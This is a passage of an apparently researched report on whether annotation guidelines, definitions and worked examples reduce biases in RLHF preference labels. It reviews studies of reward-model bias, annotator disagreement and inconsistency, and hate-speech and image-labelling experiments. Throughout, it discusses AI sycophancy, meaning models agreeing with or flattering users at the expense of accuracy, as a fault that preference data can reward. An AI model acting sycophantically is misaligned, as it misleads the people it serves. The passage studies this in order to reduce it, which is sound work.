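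If ignorance is the main cause, a definition of sycophancy would not have helped much with the hard items, but letting annotators look things up might have. Anthropic deliberately ruled out this possible remedy in its guideline, to study how well people can oversee a model in subjects they don't know. The answer key is also imperfect. The hardest group includes the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which is at least arguable, and Anthropic concedes that some of the claims it treats as misconceptions may be true.

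### Biases that start in the reward model

A biased reward model does not prove that annotators were biased. Bharadwaj and colleagues made controlled pairs of answers that differed in length, jargon or list formatting, and gave them to people and to four reward models trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. People chose the padded answer in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For needless jargon, the rates were 20.9% and 47.5%. The human figures have margins of error of about eight to ten points, much smaller than the gaps.

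The reward models chose the answer with more list structure 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often, so this preference may well come from annotators. Whether it is a fault depends on the question and on what the developer wants.

The reward models' bias toward jargon is harder to trace. In 2,500 examples from their training data, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. Yet people rejected jargon in almost four out of five controlled pairs. One plausible explanation is that technical vocabulary often accompanies technical knowledge in ordinary data, so when annotators reward the knowledge, the reward model learns to reward the vocabulary. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people also notice a feature more easily when it is the main difference between two answers. The training figures are weak evidence about annotators, since the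 collection pools datasets of different origins. Still, the reversal in the controlled pairs is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's regression, which also infers preferences from features that occur together in ordinary answers.

For sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people, who split about evenly, but the models were poor at predicting which agreeable answers people preferred. Their choices conflicted with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

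A rubric telling annotators not to reward jargon would have had little to correct in these data. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained the models on 500 to 1,000 artificial pairs per feature, in which the losing answer had the fault. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the models' preference for jargon to just over 23%, near the human rate, and their preference for length to 45.2%. Scores on a general test of reward models fell by about 0.9%. The same training for sycophancy raised the models' rate of disagreement with human choices from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, because the models already favored agreement less than people did, but with so few pairs the rise could easily be chance.

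A supposed human bias about length can also vary a lot from one dataset to another. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed experts' choices between answers to scientific questions. In SciArena, a large dataset, they found no reliable preference for longer or shorter answers. In ResearchQA, a small one, an increase of one standard deviation in relative length went with a 21.4-point higher chance of winning. All the ResearchQA pairs came from the same two models, so the length effect may partly reflect which model wrote the answer. Still, a developer who copies a warning against long answers from another project's guideline could strengthen a penalty that its own annotators already apply.

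### Disagreements a guideline could settle

While the studies so far looked for what annotators have in common, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined where they disagree, using the individual labels behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that here penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

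HelpSteer2's guideline could explain its better figures, but so could differences between the datasets in their prompts, their annotators or the form of the task. MultiPref, for example, contains many more disputes over safety, and its annotators compared answers directly instead of scoring them one at a time.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause. A dispute could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The last column below is inferred from the kind of dispute and was not tested in the study.

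| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Could a guideline settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% | Partly, with a default length |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% | Mostly, with a convention |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% | Partly, by saying when to ask and when to guess |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Only if annotators notice the error |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | No |
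| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Partly, by describing the reader |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Mostly, with a policy |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% | Mostly, with a policy |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% | Mostly, with a policy |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% | Partly, with a policy on when to attempt a task |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Neither preference is a mistake. A guideline to prefer the shorter answer when both are adequate would probably settle many such pairs, but by replacing the annotators' tastes with the developer's. Whether that improves the data depends on whether the goal is to record people's views or to apply a standard, a choice posed by Röttger and colleagues.

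Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, though errors played a part in 14% to 24% of disagreements. They base this on their own reading of the pairs. Finding a sensible reason to prefer each answer doesn't prove that the annotators acted on it, and the three researchers who sorted the disagreements agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

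Sycophancy is not among the ten causes, but the sample would have excluded any pair on which all the annotators preferred the flattering answer.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Individual annotators can score similar items very differently, which differences in taste between people don't explain. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency in two datasets where people rate single items on a scale up to 100. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. They paired similar items that the same person had rated and called the pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

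Some inconsistent scores are hard to defend. One annotator scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Other inconsistencies are more forgivable. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced on one day and evasive on the other.

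Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent ratings of exactly repeated items. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot from whatever seemed important. Items of the first kind, such as greetings, are better left out, because no rubric can give people a meaningful preference about them. A rule on whether neutrality is a virtue on contested questions could make ratings of the second kind more consistent. Because the researchers selected this small set of cases for being inconsistent, the proportions can't be used to estimate how common each problem is overall.

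When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent annotators also rated harm about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out. The researchers take this as evidence of a bias towards permissiveness.

Part of that correlation could come from the scale's ceiling, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study also has no independent answer key for harm, so a flipped verdict is not necessarily a correction. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. Both datasets also use ratings, and people may be more consistent when choosing between two concrete answers.

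Their point about wording is more directly relevant to guidelines. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can apply that reading consistently, so repeating items would not reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers improve the instrument in such cases instead of treating the answers as a diversity of values. A rubric with a definition and worked examples would be one way to do that. However, their experiments did not compare annotators who had a clearer criterion with annotators who lacked one.

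### What experts reward without stated criteria

Expertise might make a rubric unnecessary, since a specialist should know what a good answer looks like. The citation study gives some idea of how specialists judge answers when developers leave the criteria to them. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons from 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 from a pool of 31 annotators with PhD-level training. Hou and colleagues fitted a regression like Anthropic's to each dataset, and for SciArena they also controlled for which models wrote the answers and the type and subject of the question.

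In both SciArena and ResearchQA, experts preferred answers that spread their citations over more sources but contained fewer citations overall. In SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in relative source diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations with a 3.5-point lower chance. In ResearchQA, the chance was 11.7 points higher for diversity and 6.5 points lower for the number of citations. ResearchQA experts also penalised answers by 10.1 points when in-text citations did not match the reference list.

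A careful reader would penalize mismatches, as the experts did, but the other two patterns are ambiguous. A varied set of sources may show that an answer rests on broad evidence, or it may only look scholarly. The experts could open the cited papers, but the labels do not record whether they did, and none of the measures captures whether a citation supported the claim beside it. These two preferences could therefore reflect good judgement or a quick impression of the reference list.

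Hou and colleagues observe that many annotation protocols leave the criteria underspecified, especially when the annotators are experts, and that experts can also be lazy about citations. They suggest citation rubrics and tools that show annotators the relevant passages. They did not test either with human annotators, and they stress that their results are correlations.

### One set of labels, two explanations

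When these studies varied an instruction, they gave it to a model. Anthropic added a request for truthful answers before the conversations its reward model scored, and the model then selected less sycophantic answers. Hou and colleagues added a sentence about length bias to the prompt for their language model judges, and at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same. Neither experiment tested how a person would respond to the equivalent line in a guideline.

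More labels of the same kind would not show why annotators favor agreement. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer in 60% of pairs where the two answers are equally good. Every annotator could choose agreement 60% of the time, or a fifth of them could read "helpful" as "supportive" and always choose agreement while the rest split evenly (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%). A sentence defining "helpful" might remove the bias entirely in the second case but have no effect in the first.

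With enough labels per annotator, a researcher could see whether the bias toward agreement is common to all annotators or limited to a fifth of them. The labels still would not explain the bias, because that fifth might prefer agreement whatever the guideline said. Testing the guideline's effect requires giving comparable annotators different instructions for the same items.

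## Labelling experiments that vary definitions, detail and examples

Researchers outside RLHF have given different instructions to similar annotators labelling the same items, a comparison that existing preference data cannot provide. The annotators sorted social media posts, outlined surgical instruments in video frames, or guessed whether a person or a machine had written a text. Each task required one judgement about one item, whereas someone comparing two chatbot answers has to weigh several qualities at once. The experiments can therefore show whether written guidance helps people recognise a feature, but they offer much less evidence on whether people then base a choice on it.

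The results of these experiments also conflict. Full criteria raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 in one experiment, but a guideline more than twice as long had no measurable effect in another.

### Hate speech with and without full criteria

Röttger and colleagues illustrated their distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation with an experiment on 60 British workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinions. The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and had a link to detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

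| What annotators had | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A two-part definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Full criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given the short definition agreed with one another no more than those giving personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction tend to apply their own views. Agreement was much higher with the full criteria. If every annotator had the same chance of departing from the group's usual answer on every post, these percentages would imply a chance of about 15% for personal opinions and 3% for the full criteria.

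The design made disagreement likely, which left a lot of room for agreement to improve. Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and they recruited equal numbers of men and women for each group because they expected men and women to disagree. The same criteria would have had less disagreement to remove in a more ordinary sample with many clear cases. Preference data may offer similar room for improvement, given how often annotators disagreed in MultiPref.

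It is unclear which part of the criteria worked, because the experiment compared the whole package with a short definition. The paper describes the criteria only as "detailed annotation guidelines", though it recommends elsewhere that guidelines explain how to decide between classes and include illustrative examples. Röttger and colleagues also asked the group with full criteria to disregard their personal feelings, a request missing from the control prompt as printed. That one sentence is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.15 to 0.78, but a cleaner control would have included it. The guidelines and each annotator's labels are public in the repository *annotation paradigms*, so a follow-up could remove one part of the criteria at a time.

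Röttger and colleagues also measured agreement but not validity. In prescriptive annotation, the natural test of validity would be to compare annotators' labels with those of an expert who knows the criteria well.

### A definition that came with a consequence

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) had already given some reason to doubt short definitions. The study showed 56 internet users 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. Of these users, 25 were randomly assigned to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct, at the start and again above every tweet, while the other 31 saw no definition. Participants said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was on a six-point scale.

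Showing annotators the definition did not consistently raise Krippendorff's alpha, which was between 0.18 and 0.29. Forgetting the definition can hardly be the reason, because it was on the screen each time. Six researchers who knew several published definitions had reached an alpha of only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets, and when they discussed why, they found the definitions ambiguous. For example, the definitions leave open whether the claim that refugees "will live off our money", which is a generalisation and perhaps unfair, is hate speech.

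The definition did change one result, the share of tweets that participants wanted to ban. Those who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who did not (p = 0.01). But they did not call more tweets hate speech. They gave that label to 32.6% of tweets, compared with 40.3% for those who did not see the definition, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

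Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. A simpler explanation may be the definition's wording. Twitter phrased it as a prohibition, beginning "You may not", so anyone who decided that a tweet met it had more or less decided that Twitter should ban the tweet. Participants who saw the definition answered the two questions differently only 18 times out of 500. Those who didn't see it called tweets hate speech 23 percentage points more often than they supported a ban, so they must have called at least 23% of tweets hate speech while opposing a ban.

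If this reading is right, the definition did little to settle what counted as hate speech but strongly affected what people thought should be done about it. That makes this study the closest of these experiments to testing a priority rule. Telling annotators what to do with a sycophantic answer might likewise affect their choices even if the definition did not help them recognise one. The evidence is modest because the study was small and did not vary the definition and the prohibition separately.

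### Longer text and added pictures

A much larger experiment tested how much detail annotators need in their instructions. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had people outline every medical instrument in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. The annotators were 156 professionals from four labelling companies and 708 crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk. Each of these five providers annotated 234 frames four times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 14,040 annotated images.

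The minimal instructions had 168 words on seven slides. They defined a medical instrument as an elongated rigid object placed inside the patient and manipulated from outside, and gave examples such as a grasper and a scalpel. The extended version had 446 words on ten slides. It added written counterexamples, such as bandages, metal clips and needles, and covered uncommon cases. For instance, annotators should count a hole in an instrument as part of it, except when the camera is inside a trocar, the tube through which other instruments enter the body. The third version had 961 words on 16 slides and added pictures, including frames in which a red cross marked a bandage or clip that annotators should leave out.

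All three versions also stated that where objects overlap, a pixel belongs to whatever solid or liquid is nearest the camera. This works much like a priority rule, but every annotator had it, so the experiment provides no evidence about its effect.

Rädsch and colleagues scored each outline against a high-quality reference with the Dice similarity coefficient:

$$\text{DSC} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

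Here *A* is the set of pixels the annotator marked and *B* is the set in the reference. If each set contains 100 pixels and 80 are in both, the score is 0.8. They called a score of zero a severe error. An annotator who misses an instrument entirely, for example, scores zero for it.

The longer text had no statistically significant effect on severe errors or on the quality of the other outlines. Severe errors rose by a median of 0.4% across the five providers, with changes ranging from a 31.7% fall to a 14.8% rise. When Rädsch and colleagues added pictures, severe errors fell at every provider, by a median of 33.9% compared with the extended text. In their statistical model, the odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times the odds with the minimal text (credible interval 0.28 to 0.50). For example, a 20% chance of a severe error on an image would fall to about 8.5%.

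The pictures made no significant difference to how well annotators outlined an instrument once they had found it. They seem to have helped people recognise what to mark, mainly in difficult images with poor lighting or crossing instruments. This is encouraging for worked examples in rubrics, because developers want annotators to recognise faults in difficult cases.

The improvement may partly reflect captions and wider coverage rather than the pictures themselves, because the third version had more than twice as many words as the second and illustrated rare cases. Each provider used new annotators for each version but tested the minimal, extended and illustrated instructions in that order, at least ten days apart. Some other change between rounds could therefore have contributed, although it would have had to help all five providers. The experiment also used only one dataset.

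The difference between professionals and crowdworkers was larger than the effect of the pictures. With minimal text, the median company made 307 severe errors and the crowdworkers made 549, with median overlap scores of 0.93 and 0.67. In the model, a professional's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times a crowdworker's under the same conditions. Practice or software may explain some of this difference, because professionals labelled 72 images each, while crowdworkers labelled four and used a different tool. The longer text made little difference for either group. Pictures reduced severe errors by a median of 34.4% at the companies and 13.6% among crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' median overlap score started much lower and improved more, by 20.0% compared with 1.7% at the companies.

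Rädsch and colleagues surveyed 298 professional annotators, who most often blamed unclear instructions for problems at work. Respondents thought that extensive descriptions and written examples helped, yet the longer text failed. Asking annotators what they want from a guideline is still sensible, but their answers are weak evidence about what will change their labels.

A sentence in a preference-labelling rubric that warns against false premises is like the word "bandage" in a list of counterexamples. The equivalent of the picture with the red cross is a complete answer, like those annotators will see, with the fault marked. The comparison is imperfect because a picture is quick to take in and looks different from the rules around it, while a sample answer is more text that annotators may also skim.

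### Practice on real texts

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested examples in a text-only task. Crowdworkers read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. When the machine was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, untrained crowdworkers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

Clark and colleagues then recruited 1,170 new participants and gave each of them one of three kinds of brief training:

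- *Instructions* advised them to look for repetition and factual problems, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
- *Examples* were three practice texts. Participants guessed the source of each one, then saw the correct answer and an explanation.
- *Comparison* paired each practice text with one from the other source, and participants guessed which of the two a machine had written.

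| Training | Accuracy | Machine texts identified | Human texts identified | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 64% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 65% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 61% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 50% | 56% | 53% |

These figures are averages over stories, news and recipes. The rates for human texts follow from the accuracy and the rates for machine texts, assuming equal numbers of each.

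Only training with examples significantly improved overall accuracy, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. After working through examples, people correctly identified about 14 percentage points more of the machine texts, but they also mislabelled about 3 points more of the human texts as machine-written. Comparison training, the most expensive at $2.25 per participant against $1.75 for the examples, raised detection of machine texts just as much, but people then mislabelled about 8 points more of the human texts. Part of the change therefore came from a greater willingness to call texts machine-written, which helped a little because untrained participants had attributed almost two-thirds of the texts to people.

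If a test had counted only the machine-written texts that people caught, training with comparisons would have looked as effective as training with examples. For the same reason, a trial of a sycophancy rubric also needs pairs in which the user is right.

Examples also made people more confident. The share of "definitely" answers rose from 50% to 65%, while accuracy rose by only 5 points. Clark and colleagues classified the reasons given in 150 comments from untrained participants and 150 from those who had seen examples. Reasons about form, such as spelling or style, fell from 47% to 33% of the total, while reasons about content rose from 25% to 50%. This shift was an improvement because GPT-3 wrote fluently and its errors were more often in the content, but most people still did not get much better at the task. Alpha never exceeded 0.11, and higher agreement did not go with higher accuracy.

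RLHF projects sometimes ask annotators to justify their choices. If the justifications start using the rubric's terms, Clark's results give developers reason to be cautious about counting that as a success. Annotators who use a term have the fault in mind, which is some progress, but the answer they are judging may not contain it.

### Copying from the examples

Examples can also teach people things that the guideline's author never intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 language-understanding benchmarks whose questions crowdworkers had written. The workers' instructions contained about eight examples on average. Parmar and colleagues identified the most common word pattern in each set of examples, then searched for it in the workers' questions.

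On average, 73% of the examples shown to workers for a dataset shared one pattern, as did about 61% of the workers' questions. For QUOREF, a test of reading comprehension, about 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the workers' questions asked for a name in much the same words. In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. Those datasets generally had plenty of examples, so adding more examples does not necessarily solve the problem.

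A shared pattern could come from the subject, since there are only so many ways to ask how long an event lasts. To check, Parmar and colleagues had graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. The phrase "how long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For QUOREF, the name pattern appeared in 32% and 8%, respectively. Only ten people took part, so the exact figures mean little. The comparison still supports copying as a cause, but it also suggests that a good part of the "how long" pattern would have appeared without the examples.

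These participants were writing questions, whereas an annotator who picks A or B has no wording to copy. Annotators could still mistake an incidental feature of the examples for the point. In the specimen rubric, the sycophantic answer opens with "Smart thinking!" If every negative example opened with a compliment, annotators might conclude that compliments are the fault. They would then reject a correct answer that begins with "Good question" and accept one that confirms a false premise in a neutral tone. Because they had all read the same examples, they would tend to make the same mistake, and agreement would stay high. This is an extrapolation from question writing, but varying the tone, subject and length of the examples is an easy precaution.

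A trained model can inherit such patterns. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that contained the dominant pattern and tested them on questions with and without it. On average across the datasets, a smaller model scored 24.5% lower on the questions without the pattern, and a larger one scored 8.3% lower. The researchers recommend drawing examples from a large, varied pool and showing each worker a different random sample. For preference labels, this would also make annotators' mistakes less alike, so voting could remove more of them. But it might reduce agreement, which a developer could misread as a failure of the rubric.

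### Why the results conflict

The results differ partly because the tasks differ in whether there is a standard to teach. With full criteria for hate speech, the guideline defines the right label, and careful reading is almost enough. In the surgical images, the instruments are visible, and the guideline defines how to label the doubtful cases. Whether GPT-3 wrote a text is a fact that no guideline can settle, and the texts contained few reliable clues. Clark's participants may have learned about as much as there was to learn in three practice rounds.

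Some judgments about sycophancy are matters of policy that a rubric can decide, such as whether gushing praise should count against an otherwise sound answer. Others depend on facts outside the guideline, such as whether an answer has accepted a false premise. An annotator who doesn't know those facts is in much the same position as someone trying to identify GPT-3 from its prose.

The longer text failed in the surgical experiment even though there was plenty to teach, so the existence of a standard does not explain that result. The form of the examples may matter. Short definitions of hate speech left disputed cases open, and in both experiments people kept disputing them. The extended surgical text described the doubtful cases in words, but annotators improved when they were shown pictures of them. Pictures are not always necessary, since Röttger and colleagues achieved their large gain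 with guidelines for written posts. A reasonable guess is that guidance works when it settles the difficult cases in a form that annotators can match to the item in front of them, though no experiment here isolated that feature.

Inattention is another possible explanation. Clark and colleagues note that their written instructions were the easiest training to ignore, and they rejected 18.6% of participants across their experiments, for reasons that included vague explanations and failure to follow instructions. In the hate speech experiment, the full criteria were behind a link, but the 94% agreement is hard to explain unless most people opened it. Pay of at least £16 an hour may have encouraged them. Unread guidelines are a real problem, but they aren't the whole explanation. People probably saw Ross's definition, which appeared above every tweet, and the longer surgical text failed with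 full-time professionals as well as crowdworkers.

Who does the labelling may also affect how well a guideline works. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, considers small, selected groups of annotators better suited to prescriptive guidelines, and larger crowds better suited to descriptive ones. The surgical results fit this view, but the hate speech results suggest that crowdworkers can also apply a prescriptive standard consistently if the criteria are thorough.

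The researchers also measured different things. Röttger and colleagues, who report the most impressive result, measured agreement between annotators, whereas Rädsch and Clark measured accuracy against an answer key. The rise in kappa to 0.78 is good evidence that a detailed guideline can change how people label, but it should not be compared directly with Clark's five points, because the two are on different scales.

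### From recognising a fault to choosing an answer

For a rubric to change a preference label, the annotator has to notice the fault and give it enough weight. Suppose annotators notice sycophancy in 60% of the answers that contain it, and reject the answer for that reason half the time they notice. They then reject 30% of sycophantic answers for being sycophantic. If better examples helped them notice it 90% of the time, this would rise to 45%. A priority rule that everyone followed would raise it to 60%, even if annotators noticed sycophancy no more often than before.

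Almost all the evidence from these experiments is about whether annotators notice faults. Two experiments with short definitions found no consistent gain in agreement, so there is little reason to expect much from adding only a name and a one-sentence definition. The evidence for worked examples is better, especially for examples of difficult items, though in the text-only task they brought a small gain and made annotators wrongly suspect some items. Parmar's results also suggest that the examples should vary in everything except the fault.

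The only evidence here on how much weight people give to a fault is the increase in votes to ban tweets. Participants judged one tweet at a time, so they never had to give up something they liked in order to follow the rule, whereas an annotator who prefers the warmer of two answers would have to if the rule favoured the other.

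## Experiments that name a bias and ask people to avoid it

A warning about sycophancy can help only if annotators can tell a sycophantic answer from one that is merely agreeable. Li and colleagues, whose definition the specimen rubric borrowed, tested this ability in a small experiment. Other researchers have tested ways of alerting annotators to a likely bias before they judge. Psychologists who trained people to rate employees have the longest record of such research, and their results give good reason to distrust a warning on its own.

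### Recognising sycophancy from a definition

Li and colleagues turned their three conditions (a cue from the user, a shift towards it and damage to epistemic integrity) into questions that annotators answered with yes, no or indeterminate. An interaction counted as sycophantic only if all three answers were yes. For the third question, annotators also had to choose what had got worse from six possibilities, such as factual grounding, scrutiny of the premise and expressed certainty.

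The third question is the hardest. In one test item, a user says that everyone at a meeting disliked their idea and asks the model not to offer fake reassurance. The model replies that the user is probably right and should avoid pushing the idea again. Li and colleagues designed this reply to be sycophantic even though it isn't flattering, because it endorses a guess about other people's reactions with more confidence than the evidence allows. In another item, a user who is embarrassed after a presentation asks for reassurance and honesty. The model offers comfort and suggests finding one or two moments to improve, which the designers considered acceptable. An annotator who equates sycophancy with niceness would mislabel both items.

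The pilot used 48 artificial interactions, ranging from factual questions to emotional support. Li and colleagues designed 14 as clear sycophancy and most of the others as near misses, including ten agreeable answers that did no epistemic harm and six in which the model changed its position because of new evidence. Three annotators labelled all 48 without discussing them.

| Judgement | Pairwise agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
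|---|---|---|
| The user gave a cue | 80.6% | 0.46 |
| The answer moved towards the cue | 83.3% | 0.64 |
| The answer became epistemically worse | 87.5% | 0.72 |
| Final label | 86.1% | 0.67 |

Three annotators labeling 48 items give 144 pairwise comparisons, so 86.1% agreement on the final label means 20 disagreements. A single dissenter on an item produces two disagreements, so the annotators split on at most ten items and were unanimous on at least 38. That is respectable for a set with so many near misses.

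Oddly, the question that looks easiest has the lowest alpha. This is partly because most of the interactions contained a cue, which raises chance agreement and lowers alpha. The published figures imply an expected agreement of about 64% on the first question and 55% on the third. With an expected agreement of 55%, the same raw agreement on cues would have given an alpha of about 0.56. The remaining gap may come from the broad definition, since almost any message implies some assumption and annotators have to decide how faint a cue can be and still count.

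Two of the three annotators had co-written the paper, so they presumably understood the distinction already, whether or not the written rubric conveyed it. The sample is also small. If the 48 items were drawn at random from a larger pool, a rough calculation would put the alpha for the final label between about 0.5 and 0.85. More importantly, nobody labelled the items without the rubric, so we can't tell from the pilot whether the definition helped. Li and colleagues also did not report how often annotators gave each item the label it was designed to have. They present the result as preliminary evidence that people can apply the framework, which seems right. The result makes it less likely that the boundary is too vague to use, but an ordinary annotator working from the rubric might do much worse.

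### Telling annotators whose dialect they are reading

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a bias in existing labels and then tried to correct it. In two widely used datasets, tweets in African American English (AAE) were more likely to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive". One classifier trained on such labels flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets in its test data as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English.

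Sap and colleagues suspected that annotators were misreading words that are harmless within the dialect. To test this, they had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers annotate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five annotations per tweet in each condition. A control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 saw the tweet with its dialect, as detected by an automatic system, and 81 saw it with the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Both of these groups read a note explaining that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. All the workers then answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

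| Answers about AAE tweets | Control | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offensive to me: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offensive to me: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |

With "yes" scored as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both treatment groups. The average for "offensive to me" fell from 0.33 to 0.25 among workers who saw the likely race. It fell less among those who saw the dialect, and that drop was not statistically significant.

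Each worker labelled dozens of tweets, so the annotations are not independent, but the main result looks robust. If half the tweets were in AAE and judgements by the same worker correlated with each other at 0.1, the drop from 0.55 to 0.44 would still be about five standard errors.

So a few sentences and a label beside each tweet changed what people recorded, but left most of the original judgements in place. Among workers who saw the author's likely race, the rate of "yes" answers about offence to anyone was still 71% of the control rate. It is impossible to say how much of that was bias, because the sample deliberately included tweets from the toxic categories, some AAE tweets are offensive by any standard, and the experiment had no answer key to identify those tweets.

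The published comparison also cannot distinguish better judgement from greater leniency, because Sap and colleagues reported the effect on AAE tweets only. If workers had become just as reluctant to call tweets in white-aligned English offensive, the treatment would have made them more lenient in general without correcting a bias specific to the dialect. A worker who had learned the author's race might also have excused a real insult. Sap and colleagues raise the related concern that a wish not to appear prejudiced could have influenced the answers of the workers, about three-quarters of whom were white.

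It's also unclear which part of the race condition the workers were responding to. The instructions included a table of worked examples, one of which was a joke about losing a basketball game that contained a mild swear word. The table marked the joke's author as Black and the joke as not toxic. Workers in that group therefore had a reason, a rule of thumb, examples and a reminder on every item. A written guideline for preference labels would normally include the first three. To match the reminder, somebody would have to produce a note for each pair of answers, such as a note that the user's stated belief may be false.

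Telling annotators about a dialect can correct ignorance of it, but it's less likely to affect those who dislike its speakers. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that these annotators were also more likely to rate AAE itself as toxic. Both results suggest that annotators would respond unequally to a warning, though neither comes from a test of one.

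### Reminding annotators of their own opinions

The dialect experiment gave annotators information about the author, but an experiment can also prompt annotators to think about themselves. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju studied a task in which crowdworkers decide whether a statement's wording is biased or neutral. Workers' political views can easily affect these decisions. For example, someone who believes that abortion should be illegal may not see any bias in a sentence that calls it murder.

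*LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, tests whether workers' opinions affect their labels. Workers read a guideline that defines biased and neutral wording and gives several examples of both. They then label four opinionated statements on each of ten controversial topics, two on each side. After labeling the statements on a topic, they say how far they agree with a central claim about it, such as "Abortion should be legal". If they all followed the guideline perfectly, supporters and opponents of the claim would give the same labels.

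Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019), in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, then tested reminders about workers' own opinions as a remedy. The earlier design suggests judging such a remedy by whether it narrows the gap between supporters' and opponents' labels. Suppose 60% of supporters and 30% of opponents call a slanted statement neutral. If a reminder changes those figures to 50% and 40%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10, and opinion has less influence on the labels. If it changes them to 40% and 10%, workers have become more suspicious of the statement, but the gap is still 30 points. A researcher who counted only how often workers caught slanted wording would prefer the second outcome, because the average rate of "neutral" labels falls from 45% to 25%.

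For preference labels, the corresponding gap is between annotators who share the user's belief and those who reject it. Measuring it would require asking annotators one extra question per topic, after they have made their choices so that the question doesn't influence them. This gap would not capture a general preference for agreeable answers, which annotators can have whatever their own opinion.

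### What happened when raters learned to avoid errors

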